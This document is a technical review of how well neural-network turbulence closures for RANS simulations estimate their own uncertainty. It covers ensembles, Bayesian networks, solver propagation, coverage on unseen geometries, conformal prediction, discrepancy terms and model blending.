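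The group's other papers report a different result for dropout. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) compared the three network methods on the same stress model with both regimes available. Dropout was underconfident, with a spread far larger than its errors. The ensemble was the most accurate, but at one point its error in $G_2$ was 0.018 and its estimated standard deviation only 0.006. *Toward Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty of Neural Network–Based Turbulence Closures* (*Nuclear Technology*, April 2026) reaches the same conclusions about all three methods and adds a strategy for using the estimates in RANS simulations. Because dropout was underconfident in one test and severely overconfident in another, neither result supports a general rule about it. The ensemble's overconfidence in some regions is the more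 consistent finding.

### Tests on turbulence data

*Uncertainty and Error Quantification for Data-Driven Reynolds-Averaged Turbulence Modelling*, by Man and colleagues, adds a standard deviation output to the tensor basis network of Ling and colleagues. The network takes 55 inputs and outputs a single standard deviation shared by all components of $b$. Man and colleagues trained it on periodic hills with $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.5, then tested it on a hill with $\alpha=1.2$ and on a square duct.

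The stated standard deviation was a good guide to where the errors were. Its correlation with the actual error was 0.88 on the hill and 0.93 in the duct. On the hill, a band of one standard deviation contained almost all of the DNS profiles of $b_{12}$ that they plotted. In the duct, the band for $b_{11}$ mostly missed the DNS, even though the correlation was higher. The best-fit line there was

$$\text{error}\approx1.07\,\sigma+0.04,$$

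so even points with almost no stated uncertainty had a typical error of 0.04. The closure ranked the errors well but understated their size. Man and colleagues blame the shared standard deviation, because the other components of $b$ are much smaller than $b_{11}$ in the duct. A separate standard deviation for each component would be an easy way to test this.

Man and colleagues' network was less accurate than the ordinary tensor basis network, although they report that their method preserves its accuracy. Compared with SST, the new network reduced the anisotropy error by 65% on the hill and 55% in the duct, while the ordinary network reduced it by 79% and 68%. This left the new network with about 67% more error than the ordinary one on the hill and 41% more in the duct. They attribute the ordinary network's lower error to overfitting, but overfitting normally makes predictions on unseen flows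 worse. The new network trained faster, in 53 minutes instead of two hours. All these results are a priori.

Eidi and colleagues applied more of the tests above to their Bayesian network. They trained it on four hill shapes and tested it on a fifth within the same range. The error in $b$ was 0.046, the mean stated standard deviation was 0.042, and the calibration error was 0.07. The ranking of errors was much closer to perfect than to random. These are good results for a familiar type of flow, but the intervals were too narrow on new geometries.

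Their results also show that the noise-free test leaves out the scatter that the inputs could not explain, which made up almost all the stated uncertainty. The epistemic standard deviation averaged only about 0.002, so disagreement between sampled networks contributed well under 1% of the variance. Allowing more of the parameters to vary raised the epistemic standard deviation to 0.0085 but also raised the calibration error from 0.07 to 0.12, so more disagreement between networks does not necessarily make the intervals more reliable.

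### From uncertain stresses to uncertain flows

Engineers need the uncertainty of the flow, and this usually means running the solver once for each sampled stress field. Geneva and Zabaras (2018), in *Quantifying model form uncertainty in Reynolds-averaged turbulence models*, gave an early demonstration with a Bayesian version of the tensor basis network. They trained 20 networks together, moving the weights $w_i$ of each one by a small step in the direction

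$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\kappa(w_i,w_j)\,\nabla_{w_j}\log p(w_j\mid\mathcal D)+\nabla_{w_j}\kappa(w_i,w_j)\right],$$

where $\kappa$ is large for similar weights. The first term moves the networks toward a better fit, and the second pushes them apart so that they don't all end at the same peak. The training data came from LES of five flows, including a duct, periodic hills and flow around cylinders.

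For a new flow, each network predicted the stress over the whole domain, and the solver ran with that stress held fixed. Using one network per run keeps the stress smooth in space. The 20 solutions gave a mean and standard deviation for velocity and pressure.

The test flows were a backward-facing step and a wall-mounted cube at Reynolds numbers of 500, 2,500 and 5,000. At 500, the mean prediction for the step correctly showed a second recirculation zone, which the standard k–epsilon model missed. At the two higher Reynolds numbers, it was no better than k–epsilon except near the step. The spread in the predicted stress was small compared with the errors in that stress, so the networks were overconfident. But the spread in velocity grew with Reynolds number and distance downstream, as did the errors. Behind the cube, the mean stress was no better than the baseline's, but the spread was larger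 there and often covered part of the LES result.

Geneva and Zabaras assumed that the aleatoric noise in the stress was small and left it out of the solver runs, so their velocity intervals show only the disagreement between networks. Including this noise is harder because a variance at each point does not specify whether the errors in neighboring cells have the same sign, and independent errors would largely cancel. For wind-farm wakes, Eidi and colleagues therefore add smooth random fields to the stress. They estimated from the training data's errors that these stay correlated over about 600 m along the wind and 40 to 50 m across it. They have not tested how much the resulting intervals depend on these lengths.

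### Why networks can agree and be wrong

The prediction of each ensemble member can be written as

$$\mu_m=b_{\text{true}}+e+d_m,$$

where $e$ is the error that all members share and the differences $d_m$ average to zero. The spread depends only on $d_m$, and the error of the ensemble's mean is $e$. More members give a better estimate of the spread but do not reduce $e$.

The ensemble members share an error because they train on the same flows with the same inputs and usually have the same design. In the earlier example, flows A and B have identical inputs, but the correct $b_{12}$ is −0.10 in A and −0.20 in B. With equal amounts of data from both, every well-trained member predicts −0.15, so the spread is zero even though the error is 0.05 in each flow. A mean-variance network would also predict −0.15, but it would report a standard deviation of 0.05, which matches the error.

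If the training data contain only flow A, ensembles, mean-variance networks and Gaussian processes would all wrongly predict −0.10 in flow B and report almost no uncertainty. None of these methods can detect a difference between two flows that is absent from both the inputs and the data.

Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect because nothing forces the ensemble members to agree on them, though they may still agree if they extrapolate in the same way. Grogan and colleagues list several ways to diversify the members, such as tying each to a different random draw from the prior. Pushing the weights apart, as Geneva and Zabaras did, is less direct, because networks with very different weights can represent the same function. Training members with different inputs, stress relations or sets of flows could also make part of the shared error show up as disagreement.

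## Do the uncertainty estimates hold on new geometries?

Engineers most need an uncertainty estimate where they have no reference data, which usually means on a new geometry. A group at Delft University of Technology tested such estimates on new geometries in two 2026 studies, one of a Bayesian correction to the SST model and one of a Bayesian closure for the full anisotropy. In both, the intervals were much too narrow. The SST correction still made predictions more accurate for most of the new flows, so an accurate mean prediction does not mean that the interval around it is reliable.

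### Sending the uncertainty through the solver

A closure states its uncertainty for the stress, or for a correction to it, but engineers need an interval for velocity or drag. Buchanan and colleagues convert one into the other in four steps:

1. Draw one set of network weights from the posterior and compute the correction over the whole mesh.
2. Add a random field that represents the aleatoric scatter.
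3. Hold the sum fixed and run the RANS solver until it converges.
4. Repeat with new weights and a new random field, then take the mean and spread of the converged flows.

In symbols, run $s$ uses the correction

$$c^{(s)}(x)=\mu(x;w^{(s)})+\sigma(x;w^{(s)})\,\xi^{(s)}(x),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the network's mean and standard deviation, and the random field $\xi$ has mean 0 and variance 1 at every point.

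Almost all the computation goes into the solver. An ensemble of 100 runs on the training hill took about 2.5 hours, running ten at a time. The relative sampling error of a standard deviation estimated from $M$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{2M}$, or 7% for 100 runs and 16% for the 20 runs Geneva and Zabaras used.

An engineer who needs the uncertainty in the drag should compute the drag in every run and take the spread of the results. Adding up the uncertainty bands at separate points doesn't work, because the bands don't show whether errors at neighboring points have the same sign. *Quantifying and Reducing Model-Form Uncertainties in Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Simulations* gives this warning about its own velocity intervals.

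Because the correction stays fixed during each run, it cannot respond to the flow it changes. Eidi and colleagues contrast this with the sparse Bayesian closure of Cherroud and colleagues, who put the formula itself in the solver and vary its coefficients. Even with a fixed correction, Geneva and Zabaras report that some runs at higher Reynolds numbers may fail to converge in parts of the domain. They stop each run after as many iterations as the baseline needed, so part of the spread across their runs may be numerical error.

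### Why independent errors cancel

The random field in step 2 requires an assumption about how similar the errors in neighboring cells are. In the plane channel, the velocity error at a distance $Y$ from the wall is proportional to the integral of the stress error up to that point. Suppose that the stress error has standard deviation $s$ in each of $N$ equal cells. The standard deviation of the integral is then

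$$sY\ \text{ if all errors are equal},\qquad \frac{sY}{\sqrt N}\ \text{ if they are independent}.$$

With 100 cells, independent errors have a tenth of the effect. A finer mesh would reduce the effect further without making the turbulence model more accurate.

Smoothing the noise prevents much of this cancellation. Buchanan and colleagues use a field whose correlation at separation $r$ is $\exp(-r^2/L^2)$. In the channel example, when $L$ is much smaller than $Y$, the effect is about $\sqrt{\sqrt\pi\,L/Y}$ times that of equal errors. If $L$ is five of the 100 cells, this ratio is 30% instead of 10%.

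They measured the effect on the training hill with ten runs per setting. The table compares the resulting band of turbulent kinetic energy with the band from varying only the weights.

| Correlation length along the stream and across it, in hill heights | Relative width of the band |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent noise in each cell) | 0.99 |
| 0.178 and 0.054 (measured from the training errors) | 1.04 |
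| 0.355 and 0.108 (used in the study) | 1.17 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.54 |

Independent noise therefore did not widen the band. Variances add, so the aleatoric part of the spread was about 0.6 times the epistemic part at the lengths used in the study and 1.2 times at the longest. Buchanan and colleagues doubled the measured lengths because the measurement is sensitive to small-scale scatter and to the mesh, and they describe the result as a calibration choice. With ten runs per setting, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. Even the widest band here would have fallen far short of closing the coverage gaps they found on other flows.

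### One hill-trained correction on five other flows

Buchanan and colleagues trained networks on 80% of 2,378 cells in the separated shear layer of one periodic hill at a Reynolds number of 10,595 and held out the rest. The networks predict the two fields obtained by frozen inversion, an energy source for the $k$ equation and an anisotropy correction. These are large changes to SST. In the median cell of this layer, the energy source is 37% of the dissipation, and the anisotropy correction is 84% as large as the linear anisotropy.

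They then applied the networks to five new flows without retraining. The inputs came from the ordinary SST solution, so the predictions used no reference data from those flows. The table gives the share of reference values within two standard deviations of the ensemble mean, which should be about 95%. It covers only cells where the correction was active. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares the velocity error with that of uncorrected SST.

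| Flow and reference | Energy source alone: $k$ / velocity | Both corrections: $k$ / velocity | Change in velocity error, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hill, against the ideal correction | 100% / 100% | 88% / 98% | not given |
| Training hill, against LES | 29% / 4% | 31% / 9% | not given |
| Curved step, against LES | 7% / 40% | 64% / 56% | −82% |
| Steeper hill ($\alpha=0.5$), against LES | 6% / 2% | 8% / 12% | +22% |
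| Hill with $\alpha=1$, against LES | 12% / 7% | 21% / 14% | −47% |
| Gentler hill ($\alpha=1.5$), against LES | 16% / 3% | 28% / 4% | −42% |
| NASA hump, against LES | 35% / 5% | 44% / 6% | −48% |

Coverage depends on the reference as well as the flow. The "ideal correction" is the flow the solver computes with the exact fields from the inversion, so coverage against it tests only the learning and the propagation. Comparing the training hill's 88% and 98% with the curved step's 7% and 40% would exaggerate the effect of the new geometry, because the step's coverage is measured against LES, with only one of the two corrections applied.

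The intervals failed even on the training hill, where they contained 9% of the LES velocities, a smaller share than on three of the five new flows. If the errors were Gaussian, their standard deviation would be about 18 times the stated one.

Higher accuracy did not mean higher coverage. On the gentler hill, the correction reduced SST's velocity error by 42%, but the intervals contained only 4% of the LES velocities. On the curved step, adding the anisotropy correction raised the velocity error by 12% but increased coverage from 40% to 56%. Coverage was only 21% and 14% on the hill with $\alpha=1$, even though its steepest slope is almost the same as the training hill's. However, the Reynolds number is about half as high there, and the hills are further apart.

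### Where the coverage is lost

Some of the loss occurs before the solver runs. Buchanan and colleagues compared the predicted corrections with the exact fields from the inversion. About 68% of the exact values should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction.

| Flow | Energy source | Shear part of the anisotropy correction |
|---|---|---|
| Training hill | 75% | 74% |
| Gentler hill ($\alpha=1.5$) | 68% | 28% |
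| Curved step | 46% | 51% |
| Hill with $\alpha=1$ | 36% | 38% |
| NASA hump | 23% | 21% |
| Steeper hill ($\alpha=0.5$) | 10% | 28% |

They conclude that the main problem on new flows is the transfer of the learned correction, not the propagation through the solver. The table supports this, but transfer does not explain the poor coverage against LES on the training hill, even though the corrections themselves were well covered there. The ensemble has no term for what they call the correction ceiling, the error that remains even with the exact correction fields, so better training would not make its intervals cover the LES. They attribute this error partly to applying the corrections only in the shear layer.

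Training on a second flow helped mainly on that flow. Adding the curved step to the training data raised coverage of its energy source from 46% to 82%. Across the four flows that remained unseen, the average $R^2$ rose only from 0.49 to 0.51, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. On the hump, $R^2$ for the anisotropy correction rose from −0.57 to 0.41, but the share of LES values in the corrected region that fell within the two-sigma velocity intervals dropped from 6% to zero.

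### A closure for the full anisotropy

Eidi and colleagues trained their closure on periodic hills and a flat plate, then tested it on two new geometries, a converging–diverging channel and a curved step, without running the solver. The table compares the results with those for an unseen hill within the training range.

| Measure | Unseen hill | New geometries |
|---|---|---|
| Error in $b$ | 0.046 | 0.116 |
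| Average stated standard deviation | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Calibration error | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Sparsification error | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The error grew by a factor of 2.5 while the stated spread barely changed. With Gaussian errors of this size, an interval labeled 95% would contain only about half of the true values. The calibration error varied between training runs, but its average over three random starts rose from 0.06 to 0.26. The ranking of errors also became much worse, so the closure no longer reliably showed where its predictions were poor.

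The epistemic uncertainty increased on the new geometry, mostly in the regions that differed most from the training flows, but by far too little. It would have had to reach about 0.11 for the total uncertainty to match the error, and its average on the familiar hill was about 0.002.

The same study reports much better results for wind farms. Eidi and colleagues trained a correction on one aligned array of six turbines and applied it to an array with closer spacing and to a staggered one. The velocity error behind the turbines fell by 72% and 91% relative to the baseline RANS model. In the staggered array, the error was 0.015, close to the 0.012 from the exact correction.

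The closure's inputs came from the reference LES of each test array, so these were not blind predictions. No such LES exists for a planned wind farm, so the closure would have to start from the RANS flow and update its inputs as the solution changed, which brings back the feedback between closure and solver. Eidi and colleagues state this limitation clearly and leave the coupled calculation to future work. The LES velocities lay within the propagated band over much of the rotor area, but Eidi and colleagues do not treat this as an independent test of calibration.

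The layouts also shared the same basic physics. When the training data came from a single turbine, which has no interacting wakes, $R^2$ on the arrays fell to between about 0.4 and 0.7, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 after training on an array.

### Why the stated spread stays small

A posterior over weights describes which weights fit the data, given the chosen inputs and the chosen form of the closure. It does not include the possibility that an input is missing or that the form is wrong. In the earlier example, flows A and B need $b_{12}=-0.10$ and $-0.20$ at the same inputs. With $n$ training points, half from each flow, and a noise level of 0.05, the posterior for the closure's single answer has

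$$\text{mean}=-0.15,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{0.05}{\sqrt n}.$$

At $n=10{,}000$ the standard deviation is 0.0005, but the error in each flow is still 0.05. Agrawal and Koutsourelakis (2023), in *A probabilistic, data-driven closure model for RANS simulations with aleatoric, model uncertainty*, call this a "false lack of uncertainty".

The usual training formula makes the problem worse by counting every grid cell as independent evidence. Neighboring cells in one flow have similar errors, so the roughly 1,900 training cells contain much less information than 1,900 separate experiments. If each patch of 25 cells shared one error, the posterior standard deviation should be five times as large.

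Adding an aleatoric output does not close this gap, because a network trained on one hill learns only how the correction varies within that hill. The variation that matters on a new geometry is between flows, and the network has no data on it. *Uncertainty and Error Quantification for Data-Driven Reynolds-Averaged Turbulence Modelling* justifies using the predicted standard deviation as a measure of error with a derivation that assumes infinite data covering all possible inputs and targets. This assumption is likely to fail on a new geometry.

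### Recalibration

The simplest repair multiplies every stated standard deviation by one factor $c$, fitted on flows with reference data:

$$c^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\text{error}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

Rescaling the uncertainty estimates assumes that the closure is overconfident by the same factor on the target flow. In the results of Eidi and colleagues, the ratio of error to stated standard deviation was about 1.1 on the unseen hill and 2.9 on the new geometries, so a factor fitted on the hill would have corrected little of the overconfidence on the new geometries. For the energy source of Buchanan and colleagues, the two-sigma coverage implies factors of about 1 on the training hill, 3 on the hump and 6 on the steeper hill, if the errors are Gaussian. Rescaling also leaves the ranking of the points unchanged, so it cannot help an engineer find the worst predictions.

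### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past errors and needs no assumption about their distribution. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification of a Normalizing Flow Surrogate* (2026) describes the common split version. For intervals that should miss the truth with probability $a$, it works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training.
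2. Give each case a score, for example its error divided by the stated standard deviation.
3. Let $t$ be the $\lceil(n+1)(1-a)\rceil$-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, use the interval $\mu\pm t\sigma$.

The method works because the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. This requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Cells from a calibration hill and cells from a new compressor blade are not exchangeable.

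For predictions on new geometries, the natural calibration case is a whole flow, scored for example by its error in reattachment length, so the calibration set is very small. A 90% interval needs at least nine flows, because with fewer the required rank exceeds $n$ and the interval is infinite. The eight test flows in *The Closure Challenge* would allow at most an 89% (8/9) interval. These flows, which are hills, ducts and a hump, are also not a random sample of the flows that engineers compute.

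Even when the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With nine flows, $t$ is the largest of the nine scores. There is a $0.8^9\approx13\%$ chance that all nine fall among the smallest 80% of possible scores, in which case the actual coverage is below 80%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set the interval so that a single calibration set gives the desired coverage with a stated probability. One motivation is aircraft design, where data for a specific region of the aircraft are often sparse.

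Intervals can also have good average coverage when a prediction is bad. The *Normalizing Flow Surrogate* paper applies the method to a fast substitute for particle-beam simulations. Its 90% intervals contained 89.5% to 90.9% of the test values, although one predicted peak current was typically only 0.43 times the simulated value. The intervals were wide enough to include this error, but the method did not correct the prediction.

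On a different kind of flow, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event, including the event that the interval contains the truth. *C-GRPO* (2026) uses the same bound in work on language models. In the study by Buchanan and colleagues, about 30% of the hump's corrected cells had inputs more than three standard deviations from the training data. If almost no cells of the training hill lie that far out, the distance is at least about 0.3, and a 95% guarantee calibrated on the hill would fall to about 65% or less on the hump.

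Weighted versions try to correct for such a shift. They give each calibration point with inputs $q$ the weight

$$\omega(q)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(q)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(q)},$$

so that points resembling the target flow count more. A baseline RANS run could supply the target inputs without any reference data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to evaluate when there are many inputs. Where the calibration flows contain no similar points, the ratio has no finite value.

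This weighting also assumes that the same inputs give the same distribution of errors in both flows. If flows A and B have identical inputs but need different stresses, every weight equals 1 and the interval stays wrong. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) recommends estimating the loss of coverage as well as correcting for it, so the engineer would at least have a warning.

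Average coverage may not be enough. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* that existing corrections for shift mainly restore average coverage and do not control the error at individual inputs. Intervals for an impinging jet could therefore reach 90% coverage over the whole plate and still fall short of it at the impact point. Their method maps a new input to the calibration distribution, constructs an interval there, and maps that interval back. It improved coverage at individual inputs on nine data sets, but has not yet been tested on a turbulence closure with a new geometry.

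### Wider priors and ensembles

Eidi and colleagues suspect that their posterior is too narrow partly because it treats the weights as independent. They propose ensembles, posteriors that include correlations between weights, and tempering. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power below 1,

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w),\qquad T>1,$$

which is like having fewer data. It could offset the double counting of neighboring cells. However, it also widens the intervals on familiar flows, where they were already about right, and someone has to choose $T$ without data from the target flow.

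A wider prior can increase the spread at unfamiliar inputs, where the training data barely constrain the weights. It has almost no effect where plentiful data determine the answer, even if that answer is wrong for the new flow. Buchanan and colleagues let training adjust the width of their prior, so data from a single hill determined how much the weights could vary. All these fixes assume that the network can represent the correct closure with its inputs; if it can't, a wider posterior covers the true value only by chance.

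### Discrepancy terms

A discrepancy term admits that the closure itself may be wrong. Agrawal and Koutsourelakis write the stress as

$$\tau=\tau_w(U)+\epsilon,$$

where $\tau_w$ comes from a tensor-basis network and $\epsilon$ is a random stress. They divide the domain into 52 blocks, each with its own random stress. A prior keeps $\epsilon$ near zero in each block unless the data show that the network is inadequate there. Unlike uncertainty in the weights, this term does not vanish as the data increase.

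They trained the closure through the solver on a backward-facing step, using LES velocities and pressures at about 1,000 points for each of four Reynolds numbers between 300 and 1,100. At a Reynolds number of 500, the two-standard-deviation band for velocity contained the LES values in most areas and was widest around the shear layers. They used a single set of network weights, so the whole band came from the discrepancy term.

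This result is better than the Delft corrections achieved, but the test was easier because the geometry was the same and the new Reynolds number lay between two training values. The learned variances are tied to blocks of this particular step, so they can't be transferred to a different shape. Agrawal and Koutsourelakis suggest making $\epsilon$ depend on flow conditions and geometry. That would allow a transfer, but the size of the discrepancy would then come from another regression that can fail on unfamiliar flows, as can the learned perturbation sizes for eigenspace perturbation.

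Measurements from the target flow remove the need for similar calibration flows. *Quantifying and Reducing Model-Form Uncertainties in Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Simulations* represents the stress discrepancy by a few smooth patterns and adjusts them to velocity observations. This narrowed the 95% velocity intervals considerably but did not reliably recover the stress, because quite different stress fields can produce nearly the same velocity. The method also requires the true discrepancy to be smooth enough for the chosen patterns to represent. And someone has to build and measure the flow first, which the simulation was often meant to avoid.

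## Using uncertainty to restrict, blend or replace a learned closure

An engineer who has a learned closure's prediction and its uncertainty interval can accept the prediction, fall back on a standard model such as SST, run a simulation that needs more compute, or test a prototype. An interval that is too narrow, as most were on new geometries, can lead to the wrong choice. Some methods build a similar choice into the simulation by applying the learned correction only in certain regions or mixing it with other models.

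### One design limit, two intervals

Suppose the metal of a cooled turbine blade must stay below 1,150 K, and a learned closure predicts 1,120 K. (All numbers here are invented.) The prediction comes with a standard deviation of 10 K, but the closure's actual errors on such blades have a standard deviation of 30 K. Exceeding the limit in service would cost 100 units, a redesign certain to stay below it would cost 10, and an LES would cost 2.

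| | Stated: 10 K | Calibrated: 30 K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exceeding the limit | 0.13% | 16% |
| Expected cost of accepting the design | 0.13 | 16 |
| Expected cost if the true temperature were known | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| Most that better information is worth | 0.12 | 8.4 |

An engineer who relies on the overconfident interval accepts the design and sees no reason to pay for an LES. If the engineer uses the calibrated interval instead, accepting has a higher expected cost than redesigning. An accurate LES is then well worth its price, because it would probably show that no redesign is needed.

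Falling back on SST, the standard model, can also show whether the blade is likely to exceed the limit, because SST has a record on similar blades. If SST also predicts 1,120 K, and its errors in past tests of similar blades had a standard deviation of 12 K, the probability of exceeding the limit is 0.6%.

LES often takes too much computation to be practical for industrial flows along walls. Hybrids that use RANS near walls and LES elsewhere take less, but Cinnella warns that they can give badly wrong results in "grey zones" where the model is neither RANS nor LES. If no practical simulation is credible, a physical test is still an option.

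### Correcting only the separated shear layer

The classifier that confines the corrections of Buchanan and colleagues to separated shear layers marks a cell if

$$\frac{|D|}{|P|+|D|}\le0.55,\qquad \frac{k}{k+\frac12|U|^2}\ge0.12,\qquad \widehat{Re}_\Omega\ge0.02.$$

Here $P$ and $D$ are the production and destruction of $k$ in the SST model. The last quantity is the vorticity Reynolds number $d^2|\Omega|/\nu$, where $d$ is the distance from the wall, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the domain.

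The balance of production and destruction cannot identify a shear layer by itself, because the two terms are also equal in the logarithmic layer of an attached flow, where the ratio is 0.5 and meets the condition. The turbulence-intensity condition excludes that layer. At $y\,u_\tau/\nu=100$, for example, $k$ is about $3.3u_\tau^2$ and $U$ about $16u_\tau$, which gives 0.02. The vorticity condition moves the marked region a few cells away from the wall.

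The intensity contains the mean velocity, so the marked region depends on the observer's frame. Because of the rescaling, enlarging the computational domain can also change which cells are marked.

A bigger limitation is that the classifier identifies only where SST tends to be wrong. The learned correction may be wrong there too, as it was on the steeper hill. An engineer can also apply just one of the two corrections. On the NASA hump, the energy source alone cut SST's velocity error by 64%, compared with 48% for both corrections together.

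*Development of a Generalizable Data-driven Turbulence Model* (2024) shows why a learned correction should be kept out of attached boundary layers. It compares a field-inversion correction restricted in this way with one that can act anywhere. Behind the NASA hump, both closely matched the measured skin friction. On top of the hump, the unrestricted version's mean squared error was 160% of SST's, while the restricted version's was about the same as SST's. The hump supplied training data, so this result supports the restriction but doesn't show that the correction transfers to new flows.

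The exact boundary of the corrected region may matter less. *Classifying regions of high model error within a data-driven RANS closure* (2021) tested six learned classifiers on wind-turbine wakes, with ideal corrections, and the velocity profiles hardly changed from one classifier to another.

An abrupt boundary can still destabilize the solver, because the momentum equation contains the derivative of the stress. If the learned stress drops from $\Delta\tau$ to zero between neighboring cells of width $h$, the force there is about $\Delta\tau/h$, which doubles if the cell width is halved. Applying the mask to the force instead of the stress avoids this spike, but the correction no longer conserves momentum. Buchanan and colleagues report that the jump in their mask caused no instability. *Enhancing the SST Turbulence Model with Symbolic Regression* (2023) uses a smooth switch, $\tanh(r)$,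 where $r$ is a ratio of local flow quantities. In the shear layer behind the curved step, $r$ is about 1 to 10, so the switch lies between 0.76 and 1.

### Weighting several expert models

A mixture of experts combines closures each built for one type of flow. *Machine-learning-assisted Blending of Data-Driven Turbulence Models* (Oulghelou, Cherroud et al., 2024) uses plain SST for attached flow, one expert for separated flow and another for jets. The separated-flow expert adds an energy source equal to about 68% of the linear model's production, along with a $T_2$ term. The jet expert reduces the linear stress by a quarter.

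They ran all three models on every training flow and compared the streamwise velocity with reference data. If $e_M$ is the velocity error of model $M$ at a point, its weight there is

$$w_M=\frac{\exp(-e_M^2/2s^2)}{\sum_L\exp(-e_L^2/2s^2)}.$$

A smaller width $s$ shifts weight toward the more accurate models. For three models with errors of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, $s=0.1$ gives weights of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, while $s=0.01$ gives almost all the weight to the best model. Oulghelou and colleagues considered five powers of ten for $s$ and chose the one that made the weighted average velocity most accurate.

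A random forest then learned to predict the weights from 11 local features of the SST solution. For a new flow, they run SST, predict the weights, and run the solver again with the blended corrections

$$b^\Delta=\sum_M w_M\,b^{\Delta,M},\qquad R=\sum_M w_M\,R^M.$$

SST's own corrections are zero, so giving it more weight simply shrinks the learned part.

The table shows mean absolute errors on two flows that neither the experts nor the forest had seen.

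| Flow and quantity | SST | Separated-flow expert | Jet expert | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plate, velocity $U/u_\tau$ | 0.42 | 1.45 | 6.27 | 0.70 |
| Flat plate, skin friction (×10⁻⁴) | 0.84 | 3.7 | 11 | 1.7 |
| NASA hump, velocity / reference speed | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| NASA hump, skin friction (×10⁻⁴) | 7.5 | 4.2 | 21.7 | 3.9 |
| NASA hump, pressure coefficient | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

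On the hump, the blend predicted a separation bubble 0.52 chord lengths long, close to the measured 0.53. SST predicted 0.62 and the separated-flow expert 0.41. Since the two models erred in opposite directions, almost any average of them would have been more accurate.

On the flat plate, the blend's skin-friction error was twice SST's. The forest gave the jet expert substantial weight in the logarithmic layer, where that expert is least accurate. It did so even though the training data included a plane channel in which SST received nearly all the weight. Oulghelou and colleagues conclude that this weighting had little effect on accuracy, but the blend's velocity error was 67% higher than SST's.

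The researchers found no sign of trouble in their checks before the test. The forest predicted weights at held-out points with an $R^2$ of 0.99, but these points were a random 20% of those in the training flows. In two-dimensional plots, the flat plate's features also lay mostly within the range of the training data.

They also ran the blend on a NACA 0012 airfoil at a Reynolds number of 6 million. The blend gave the jet expert little weight and reproduced the main trends in lift and drag. SST was more accurate than the separated-flow expert in most of these cases, and the comparison includes no error figures for the blend.

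A 2025 method by Cherroud and colleagues, which Oulghelou and colleagues build on, averages the finished solutions instead of the corrections. The spread between the models then gives an uncertainty estimate,

$$\operatorname{Var}[U]=\sum_M w_M\,(U_M-\bar U)^2,\qquad \bar U=\sum_M w_MU_M.$$

Averaging the flows predicted by several models requires one simulation per model, and the averaged flow generally doesn't satisfy the governing equations. *Efficient and Accurate Surrogate Modeling of Turbulent Flows via Space-Dependent Aggregation* (2026) reduces the computation by combining the averaging with fast approximations of the RANS solutions. Blending the models' corrections instead gives a single flow consistent with the equations, but it doesn't give a spread of predictions.

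The spread can also be misleadingly small. *Enhancing non-intrusive Reduced Order Models with space-dependent aggregation methods* (2024) warns that mixtures of experts tend to give one model most of the weight in each region without accounting for the uncertainty in that choice. If two models predict velocities of 0.3 and 0.5, equal weights give a standard deviation of 0.10, but weights of 0.98 and 0.02 give only 0.028, even if the model with the larger weight is wrong.

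Newer mixtures choose between experts in other ways. *Progressive Mixture-of-Experts with autoencoder routing for continual RANS turbulence modelling* (2026) chooses with autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their inputs. *Assisted Turbulence Modeling via Data Assimilation and Machine Learning for Turbomachinery Flows* (2026) combines three corrections according to the geometry of the compressor. Using geometry adds no feedback between closure and solver, but it ignores local flow conditions, which the researchers plan to include later.

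### Falling back where the stated uncertainty is high

The simplest fallback rule uses the learned closure where its stated standard deviation is below a threshold and the baseline elsewhere. For the five invented predictions A to E from the discussion of calibration, the learned closure's mean error is 0.026. If the baseline's error is 0.020 at every point, a threshold of 0.025 switches D and E to the baseline and reduces the mean error to 0.017. A perfect switch would also use the baseline at B, where the learned closure is overconfident, and reduce the mean error to 0.015.

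Such a switch may hardly react to a new geometry. The spread predicted by Eidi and colleagues' closure barely changed on a new geometry, so most of the bad predictions would probably have passed a threshold set on the familiar hill. A switch based on Grogan and colleagues' deep ensemble would have a similar weakness near the edge of the training data.

A smooth version weights the two models by their uncertainty. If their errors are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_l$ for the learned closure and $\sigma_b$ for the baseline, the best weight for the learned closure is

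$$w=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_l^2}.$$

With $\sigma_b=0.05$ and a stated $\sigma_l$ of 0.02, the weight is 0.86. If the true $\sigma_l$ is 0.10, the weight should be 0.20, and a blend that uses 0.86 has a typical error of 0.087, compared with 0.05 for the baseline alone. So although smoothing the switch helps the solver, it doesn't correct an inaccurate uncertainty estimate.

Switching during the simulation can also prevent convergence. If the learned closure changes the flow enough to push a cell's uncertainty above the threshold, and the baseline then brings it back below, the solver may alternate between the two indefinitely. Buchanan and colleagues and Oulghelou and colleagues avoid this by computing the mask or the weights once, from the SST solution. But if SST puts the shear layer in the wrong place, the correction will also be applied in the wrong place.

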